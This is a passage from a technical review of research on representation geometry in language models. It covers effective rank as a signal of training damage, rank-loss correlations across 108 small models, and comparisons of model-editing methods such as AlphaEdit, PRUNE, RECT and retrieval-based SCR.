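| GSM8K, learning rate × 8 | +14 to +18 | +3 to +4 | 2.97 to 2.99 | 1.09 to 1.11 |

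With the first seed, RankMe rose by 14.4 under the excessive learning rate and by 13.7 under training on GSM8K, starting from the same model. The loss on mathematics problems went up to 2.22 under the excessive learning rate and down to 1.09 under GSM8K training. The rise in RankMe therefore did not show whether the model had become better or worse at predicting mathematical solutions.

These losses are the experiment's closest test of reasoning, but they measure how well a model predicts the text of a worked solution, not whether it reaches the right answer. All the results come from one model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the large rise in rank comes from a single way of damaging it.

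### Can rank serve as an early warning?

Wang also tested whether a spectrum can reveal damage before the loss does. A monitor computed five geometric measures every ten steps and checked each for unusual rises and falls. It added up small deviations over time and raised an alarm when any total crossed a threshold. Wang set the thresholds using the ordinary runs of two seeds and tested them on the third, rotating through all three. For comparison, a simple alarm went off when the held-out loss exceeded its normal average by three standard deviations.

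The geometric monitor detected all nine damaged runs within 10 to 60 steps, while the loss alarm detected them within 10 to 30. The monitor was faster in only one run, by one ten-step interval. It also raised a false alarm on the ordinary run of every held-out seed, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, while the loss alarm raised none. Ordinary runs varied more between seeds than within a run, so two of them were too few to set reliable thresholds.

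In all three tests, an alarm that responded only to falls in centred RankMe missed the model trained on eight repeated examples. Responding to rises as well fixed this, and whether a rise or a fall set off the first alarm helped identify the kind of damage. That could help diagnose a bad run, but loss on held-out text gives a faster and more reliable warning when it can be computed.

### Low rank across 108 training runs

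Wang's models all share the same pre-training. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) instead trained 108 small models from scratch, modelled on AI2's OLMo. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* focuses on the effective rank, computed from singular values, of the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into next-token scores. This is the rank of the weights, not of the hidden states, and either can be low without the other.

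Earlier work attributed saturation, in which a small model starts to get worse late in training, to a low-rank output matrix. Pythia-14M fits that account, since its loss rises towards the end of training as the effective rank of its output matrix drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks ran sequentially instead of in parallel. The OLMo model showed neither the late rise in loss nor the sharp drop in rank.

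They then trained that model on fewer tokens with a smaller batch size. The effective rank fell substantially, yet the loss did not rise late in training, so a low rank was not enough to cause saturation in this model. But the rank fell more gradually than in Pythia-14M, so a sudden fall might still do harm. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel design of Pythia's blocks, though they did not isolate its effect.

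Across all 108 models, a higher effective rank of the output matrix went with a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Controlling for training settings shrank the correlation to −0.13, which was not statistically significant. For the last layer's hidden states, a higher rank went with a *higher* loss instead, but the same controls similarly shrank that correlation from 0.77 to −0.12.

Training settings explain much of the mismatch between rank and performance because they affect the two separately. Larger batches consistently raised the output matrix's rank, but the loss improved only up to a certain batch size and then got worse. Lowering the learning rate to only 10% of its peak, instead of close to zero, also gave a higher rank and a worse loss. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

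One result gives more support to the view that a collapsed model can be fragile even when it performs well. Kulkarni and colleagues quantised the models, storing their weights at lower precision, which changes many of them slightly. Some of the smallest models had performed well despite a very low effective rank, but their loss rose severely after quantisation. These models were trained with weak weight decay. Weight decay normally keeps weights small, so weakening it may have made the weights harder to round, and low rank is not the only possible explanation.

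Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational, and they call for experiments that change rank directly while holding other factors constant. Their counterexamples show that low rank doesn't always harm a model, but they can't exclude harm under particular conditions. The study also measures loss rather than reasoning, and its models are too small for serious reasoning tests.

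### Removing directions on purpose

*When Less is More* (2026) includes an experiment of roughly this kind on models that compress text. One language model, the compressor, turns a passage into a small set of vectors called memory tokens, and a second model tries to reconstruct the passage from them. At a compression rate of 16, a passage of 256 tokens becomes 16 vectors.

Compressors with more parameters often preserved the passage less faithfully. They replaced unusual facts with familiar ones, such as turning a white strawberry red, or swapped who did what to whom. Larger compressors also produced memory tokens with a higher effective rank, which rose from 857 for Qwen3-0.6B to 1,169 for Qwen3-32B. But their vectors also had more dimensions, so effective rank fell from 84% to 23% of the dimensions available. The larger compressors' memory is therefore more collapsed only when effective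 rank is measured relative to the number of dimensions.

The direct test removed the weakest principal directions from finished memory tokens produced by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 compressor, without any retraining. The table lists three scores for each portion of the spectrum kept. The first score measures how closely the reconstruction matches the passage. The other two are accuracy on questions about facts that contradict common knowledge and accuracy on questions about exact details and relations.

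| Memory tokens | Reconstruction | Unusual facts | Details and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B compressor, unchanged | 84.2 | 89.3 | 72.9 |
| 8B compressor, 90% kept | 84.9 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| 8B compressor, 75% kept | 79.3 | 78.0 | 66.9 |
| 8B compressor, 50% kept | 72.8 | 73.1 | 58.4 |
| 4B compressor, unchanged | 86.2 | 94.1 | 82.3 |

Mild removal helped slightly, but stronger removal caused much larger losses. The gain on unusual facts was about 23 of 1,356 questions, which is small enough that the test should be repeated with other models and compression rates. *When Less is More* attributes the pattern to the weak tail of the spectrum holding mostly vague variation, while stronger directions hold information from the passage.

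After the mild removal, the 8B compressor's spectrum was about as concentrated as the 4B compressor's, but the 4B compressor still did better on every test. Two sets of memory tokens can therefore have similar spectra but preserve different amounts of a passage, because the spectrum doesn't show which information lies along which direction.

Since the same model produced all the 8B memory tokens, differences in training can't explain these results. But removing a direction also removes whatever information it carried, so the losses could come from missing information rather than from having fewer dimensions. The experiment also tests memory for a passage, not reasoning. *When Less is More* reports results on five reasoning tasks, with the worked examples in the prompt compressed. Average accuracy fell from 65.2% with the smallest compressor to 60.9% with the largest, but that comparison varies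 the size of the compressor, not the number of directions, so it can't show whether having fewer directions impairs reasoning.

### What would a causal test need?

Effective rank can change without any change in a model's answers, at least in exact arithmetic. Take the last hidden state h, after the final normalisation, and multiply it by an invertible matrix D. If the output matrix E becomes ED⁻¹, the next-token scores stay the same:

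(ED⁻¹)(Dh) = Eh

Suppose the hidden states have two directions with singular values 10 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.4. If D scales the first direction by 0.1, both singular values become 1 and the effective rank rises to 2. The model gains no ability, because ED⁻¹ reverses the scaling. The opposite change would make the space look more collapsed without reducing the model's ability. Scaling is irreversible only when it multiplies a direction by exactly zero, because no matrix can then recover the lost information.

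The model's sensitivity to errors does change. An error e in the new hidden state shifts the scores by ED⁻¹e, so if D has shrunk a direction to a tenth of its former size, an error of a given size along it has ten times its former effect. Low-variance directions can therefore make a model easier to damage, even though they do no harm while the model is undisturbed. Ren and colleagues make a similar claim about edits, which is different from claiming that a low-dimensional model reasons badly.

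A test of the second claim has to change the number of directions while holding three other things fixed:

- **Length.** Removing directions shortens the hidden states. The experimenter can restore their original lengths afterwards, and run a control that takes the same total variance from strong directions by shrinking them without emptying them.
- **Content.** Some directions carry information that the task needs. The experimenter can remove equally many directions with equal variance from two groups, one from which a simple classifier can read the intermediate results of a problem and one from which it can't. If only the first removal does harm, the cause is the missing information and not the dimension.
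- **Training.** Every version should start from the same trained model. If the method requires more training, as a penalty on collapse does, the control should use the same data, the same number of steps and an equally strong penalty that leaves the spectrum alone.

The test also needs problems with different numbers of steps, such as sums of two, four and eight numbers, along with measures of simple recall and perplexity. If removing directions hurt all of these equally, the damage would be general. If accuracy fell faster on longer problems, no matter which equally strong directions the experimenter removed, that would be good evidence that reasoning itself depends on the number of dimensions.

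## Can a model be edited without disturbing its geometry?

Several editing methods restrict the weight change to protect the rest of the model, so they are useful for testing Ren and colleagues' causal account. If a method preserves the geometry of the hidden states and the model keeps its abilities, that supports the account. But most restrictions change several things at once. A method that protects certain directions may also make the update smaller, so it should be compared with an equally small update that lacks the protection.

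### Smaller updates

RECT, introduced in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), compares each entry of an update with the weight it would alter. It keeps a set percentage of entries with the largest relative changes and sets the rest to zero. GPT-2 XL did better on most general tasks, including summarisation and question answering, with this reduced update than with the full one. Setting more entries to zero preserved more of the model's general ability, but keeping only the top 20% could harm the edit itself.

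RECT does not select directions by their strength, and it can spread an update over more of them. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has rank one. Setting the 1 to zero leaves rows (4, 2) and (2, 0), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank rises to two while the matrix's overall size falls only from 5 to 4.9. RECT's benefit is therefore evidence that the size of an update matters, but it is weak evidence about geometry.

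A norm constraint limits size more directly, by adding a penalty for the squared size of the update. Let k be the key of the edited subject and r = v − Wk the change in output that the edit needs. The editor minimises

‖Δk − r‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

and the solution is Δ = rkᵀ/(kᵀk + λ). The output then moves by a fraction kᵀk/(kᵀk + λ) of r. If λ equals kᵀk, the edit gets only halfway to its target, so a tighter constraint costs reliability.

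The penalty shrinks the shift in every direction by the same factor. Suppose it limits the shift of a hidden state to 0.1. The shift can then be at most a tenth of the typical spread in a direction where that spread is 1, but it can still be 100 times the typical spread in a direction where that spread is 0.001. If amplification in very weak directions ruins edited models, a norm constraint would have to be extremely tight to prevent it.

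### Limiting the condition number

PRUNE, introduced in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), targets the condition number of the edited weight matrix. *LyapLock* (2025), a paper on sequential editing, summarises the reasoning: the condition number rises with the number of edits, and a higher condition number means more disturbance to what the model already stores. PRUNE therefore shrinks the large singular values of the update.

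Suppose a weight matrix has singular values 10 and 1, so its condition number is 10. If a series of edits adds 90 along the strong direction, the condition number rises to 100. If PRUNE cuts that addition to 10, the condition number rises only to 20. PRUNE protects the weak direction less, because an update can lower the smallest singular value by as much as the update's own largest singular value. Only an update whose largest singular value is below 1 is certain not to reduce the smallest singular value to zero.

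In LLaMA-2-7B, general ability often fell rapidly when the condition number rose sharply, and PRUNE kept the condition number much lower under MEMIT. Over 100 ROME edits, applying PRUNE several times instead of once raised the three edit scores from 99, 92 and 74.1 to 100, 98 and 76.1, while four scores for general ability changed by a point or less.

This measures the spectrum of the weights, not that of the hidden states. Even if a matrix has equal singular values, its outputs will lie in a low-dimensional subspace if its keys do.

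### How AlphaEdit works

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict which inputs an update responds to. They estimate the keys that a model already uses by taking 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and making their keys the columns of a matrix K₀. An update Δ changes the output for these keys by ΔK₀. If ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the block's output for every one of those keys stays exactly the same.

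To find such an update, the method computes the eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of K₀K₀ᵀ, the uncentred covariance of the keys. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared lengths of all keys along that eigenvector. An eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key has any component in that direction. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every eigenvector with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 and form the matrix

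P = Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

where the sum covers only the eigenvectors they kept. Multiplying a key by P removes everything except its part in the nearly unused directions. AlphaEdit then applies ΔP instead of Δ.

The remaining disturbance is small because only the kept eigenvalues contribute to it:

‖ΔPK₀‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δeᵢ‖² ≤ 0.01 ‖ΔP‖²

If the update has a squared size of 1, the squared shifts of all 100,000 preserved outputs add up to at most 0.01, so the typical shift is at most about 0.0003 per key. The protection is much weaker if the software averages over the keys instead of summing, because the typical shift could then be as large as 0.1. The effect of the cut-off also depends on the scale of the keys. Doubling every key multiplies the eigenvalues by four and can push directions over the cut-off, even though the shape of the cloud has not changed.

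The update has to write the new facts too. With K₁ for their keys, V₁ for the wanted outputs and Kₚ for the keys of earlier edits, AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The middle term is a norm constraint, and the last one discourages changes to earlier edits. Setting the derivative to zero and writing R for V₁ − WK₁ gives

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

MEMIT's solution for sequential editing is similar, but has K₀K₀ᵀ inside the inverse and no P. MEMIT therefore penalizes disturbance of preserved keys and balances that penalty against fitting the new facts, while AlphaEdit prevents nearly all such disturbance. AlphaEdit protects its own earlier edits only with a penalty.

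For one new fact and no earlier edits, the formula reduces to

ΔP = r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

Suppose keys have three entries and the preserved keys never use the third. P keeps only the third entry. For a new key (1, 1, 3), kᵀPk is 9, so the output moves by 90% of r, while the preserved outputs don't move. For a new key (1, 1, 0.1), kᵀPk is 0.01, so the output moves by only about 1% of r. So AlphaEdit works only if a substantial part of the subject's key lies in directions that the preserved keys barely use.

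### Scores after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into each of three models in 20 successive updates of 100 facts each. The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B, in percent. On CounterFact, the first two scores are the share of prompts for which the new answer is more probable than the original one. The third is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the correct answer is still more probable than the new one. On ZsRE, the right answer must be the model's top prediction.

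| Method | CounterFact: edited prompts | CounterFact: rewordings | CounterFact: related subjects | ZsRE: edited prompts | ZsRE: unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 18.5 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 | 64.8 | 49.8 | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 86.1 | 31.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 | 32.6 |

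CounterFact scoring compares two probabilities, so a broken model scores about 50% by chance. ROME's 64.4% is therefore a poor result, as its 2.0% on ZsRE confirms. PRUNE's code was not public, so Fang and colleagues used their own implementation to produce its scores.

AlphaEdit, which protects specific directions, is clearly the best method on LLaMA3-8B, but on GPT-J it is only slightly ahead of RECT, which mostly makes updates smaller. On GPT-J, RECT scored 98.8% on edited CounterFact prompts and 72.2% on related subjects, compared with 99.8% and 75.5% for AlphaEdit.

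AlphaEdit also affected related subjects, on which LLaMA3-8B lost about 22 points. Its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and a related subject may share some of the edited subject's unusual directions.

On six general language tasks, LLaMA3-8B kept its original performance through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the other methods approached zero by 2,000. Fang and colleagues also added the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, leaving the rest of each method unchanged. Edit scores improved by 28% on average and general ability by 43%. This is the best evidence that the projection itself helps. However, projecting a matrix can only reduce its size, so the evidence would be stronger with a control that shrank each update by the same amount without choosing its directions.

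### Independent tests

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code, got nearly the original edit scores after 2,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage for edited CounterFact prompts and the second is for related subjects.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
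| Llama3-8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

By 5,000 edits, all four models did no better than a coin toss. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may have filled up, which is possible because a space with N directions has room for at most N independent edits. But the models differ greatly in size, so they should run out of room at different points. GPT-J also recovered after 5,000 more edits, which is strange because further edits should not repair a model. Its scores on general tasks declined only gradually, so a faulty run or evaluation at 5,000 edits is plausible. Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

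The general-task results for Llama3-8B are easier to interpret. Several scores fell steadily after 5,000 to 7,000 edits. On MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also got worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. AlphaEdit does protect the model's general abilities, but only up to some number of edits, and the original test stopped before reaching that number.

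AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, scoring 99.8% on edited prompts and 80.0% on related subjects, but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The Phi-3 result probably has little to do with geometry. Even before editing, Phi-3 was barely better than chance at ranking true answers higher, which suggests a fault in the setup.

Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2's problem is a normalisation step that rescales the feed-forward block's output before it joins the residual stream. This step could keep a new fact from taking effect, but it would not remove the protection for preserved keys, because an unchanged output is still unchanged after rescaling. Gemma-2's score on related subjects fell from 86% to 55%, so something else must have gone wrong too.

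They could not reproduce AlphaEdit's scores for generated text. With Llama3-8B, the similarity between generated text and a reference article was 3.4, whereas Fang and colleagues reported 32.4. Part of the problem was probably a bug in the code that generates text. Replacing that code brought the unedited models closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. Either another bug remains or the edits damage writing in a way that comparing probabilities doesn't detect.

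The measured success of an edit also depends on how answers are scored. When Ren and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write its answers freely, AlphaEdit's reliability on ZsRE was 69%, far below the 94.5% that Fang and colleagues reported for a closely related model.

### Unused inputs and weak outputs

AlphaEdit depends on keys varying little in many directions, while Ren and colleagues treat directions with little variation as a danger. The two positions are compatible because AlphaEdit's unused directions are in the space of keys, the inputs to the weight matrix W, and the weak directions in the amplification argument are in the space of hidden states, its outputs.

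The formula for a single edit separates the two. When the edited matrix receives some other key q, its output shifts by sr, where r is the change that the edited fact needed and

s = (Pk)ᵀq / (1 + kᵀPk)

Let u be a principal direction of the outputs and σ its singular value over n samples. The relative change rate along u is then

√n |s| |uᵀr| / σ

AlphaEdit makes s close to zero for preserved keys, but it doesn't limit the second factor, |uᵀr|/σ, which can be very large when σ is tiny. This is the factor that concerns Ren and colleagues. An edit can therefore point along the weakest output direction. Such an edit will have little effect on most text, but it will affect text about the edited subject.

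The two spaces can also have very different dimensions. A feed-forward block in T5-3B has keys with 16,384 entries and outputs with 1,024. The keys could occupy only 1,024 of their 16,384 dimensions, and the outputs could still fill all 1,024 of theirs. Low-dimensional keys therefore don't imply that the outputs have collapsed.

There are risks on the input side too. A direction that is unused in Wikipedia facts may be important for program code or another language, and AlphaEdit allows edits to change the model's response there. Even for preserved keys, a very small s may not be enough if an output direction is almost empty. Ren and colleagues' figures imply a typical signal of 10⁻⁸ along the weakest direction at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If u is that direction, s is 0.0001, and r has a component of 0.01 along u, the shift is 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the typical signal.

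### Did AlphaEdit preserve the geometry?

Fang and colleagues compared hidden states from 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits. They used t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep nearby points close together. The points from before and after editing overlapped closely with AlphaEdit but moved apart with the other methods. Measures of overlap and distance gave the same result. But t-SNE does not preserve variances, so the maps can't show whether the hidden states lost dimensions or whether weak directions changed.

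Ren and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared the strongest principal directions before and after editing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DeepSeek model, again at layer 30. The measure they used equals 1 when the space has not moved.

| Edits | AlphaEdit, strongest 10 | AlphaEdit, strongest 200 | ROME, strongest 10 | ROME, strongest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.412 |
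| 20 | 0.999 | 0.925 | 0.274 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

ROME became much less reliable between 10 and 20 edits, just as the ten strongest directions changed. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit was still reliable on most edits, and those ten directions had hardly moved, although the larger space had. The DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. The measurements are not entirely dependable, though. In Llama-2-13B, the value for the ten strongest directions under ROME rose from 0.004 after nine edits to 0.992 after ten, but one more edit is unlikely to have restored the original space.

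The relative change rate fits the results less well. At every measured layer from 5 to 30, a single AlphaEdit edit pushed the rate above 1 in nearly all directions, the same number as a single ROME edit. By the theory's measure, the two methods therefore start out equally harmful. Ren and colleagues report that the rate stays more stable under AlphaEdit as edits accumulate, which could explain why the methods diverge later. But for AlphaEdit, none of the four edit scores had a statistically significant correlation with the median rate, and generalisation even tended to rise with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's projection weakens the link between the rate and the scores. AlphaEdit's reliability also changed little over most of the sequence, which leaves less variation for the rate to explain.

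AlphaEdit therefore supports a modest version of the causal explanation, namely that protecting a model from broad changes helps preserve both its strong directions and its abilities. It gives little support to the claim that damage comes from the weakest directions, because AlphaEdit doesn't protect them. None of these experiments tracked the full singular-value spectrum of hidden states or their effective rank as edits accumulated.

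### Protecting the arrangement of the weights

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) focuses on how a matrix's weight vectors are arranged relative to one another. Hyperspherical energy measures how crowded they are:

HE = Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖⁻²

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different vectors. Two vectors at a distance of 1 have an energy of 2. At half that distance, the energy is 8.

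The paper shows how weight changes limit the change in energy. To first order, a pair's contribution changes by at most 2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖⁻³ times the size of the change in their difference, which is at most ‖Δwᵢ‖ + ‖Δwⱼ‖. Adding up all pairs gives

|ΔHE| ≤ Σₖ (4 Σⱼ ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖⁻³) ‖Δwₖ‖

where the inner sum leaves out j = k. Small changes to the weights therefore keep the energy nearly constant, especially if no two vectors are close together. At a distance of 0.1, a neighbour contributes 1,000 times as much to the bound as it would at a distance of 1.

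Unchanged energy does not guarantee unchanged outputs, because rotating all the weight vectors together preserves every distance between them, and hence the energy, but can completely change what the block outputs. Stable energy also cannot replace a spectrum of hidden states, because it depends only on the weights and not on the keys that real text produces.

### Leaving the weights alone

A model can also use new facts without changing its weights. SCR, a retrieval method, stores the facts as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues compared SCR with editing on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after a sequence of ZsRE edits. GRACE, also in the table, leaves the original weights unchanged too, but it stores changes to hidden states in a codebook rather than facts as text.

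| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.2 |

SCR's average is about two and a half times AlphaEdit's. Its largest relative advantage is in portability, where the model has to combine a new fact with others. SCR also did best in nearly all tests on events, which involve several related facts. Three of this comparison's five authors also wrote the 2025 paper on SCR, so an independent replication would be valuable.

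Much of SCR's advantage probably comes from giving the model a written fact to use in its reasoning. The result doesn't show that SCR does better because it leaves the geometry intact. GRACE has the same locality as the unedited model, but its average is below AlphaEdit's because it hardly helps with reworded questions. Fang and colleagues found the same weakness in LLaMA3-8B, where GRACE scored 93.6% on edited ZsRE prompts and 1.0% on rewordings.

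Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and accept that parameter editing may still work under careful constraints or with better regularisation. For example, mathematics scores were nearly unchanged after 100 edits with AlphaEdit.

Retrieval also slows down answers, because every question requires a search and a longer prompt. A parameter edit adds no such delay, though it takes longer to make than adding a text to SCR's store. Ren and colleagues measured the retrieval delay for answers of 50 tokens. It would probably be a smaller share of the total time for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer, since the search happens only once per question.
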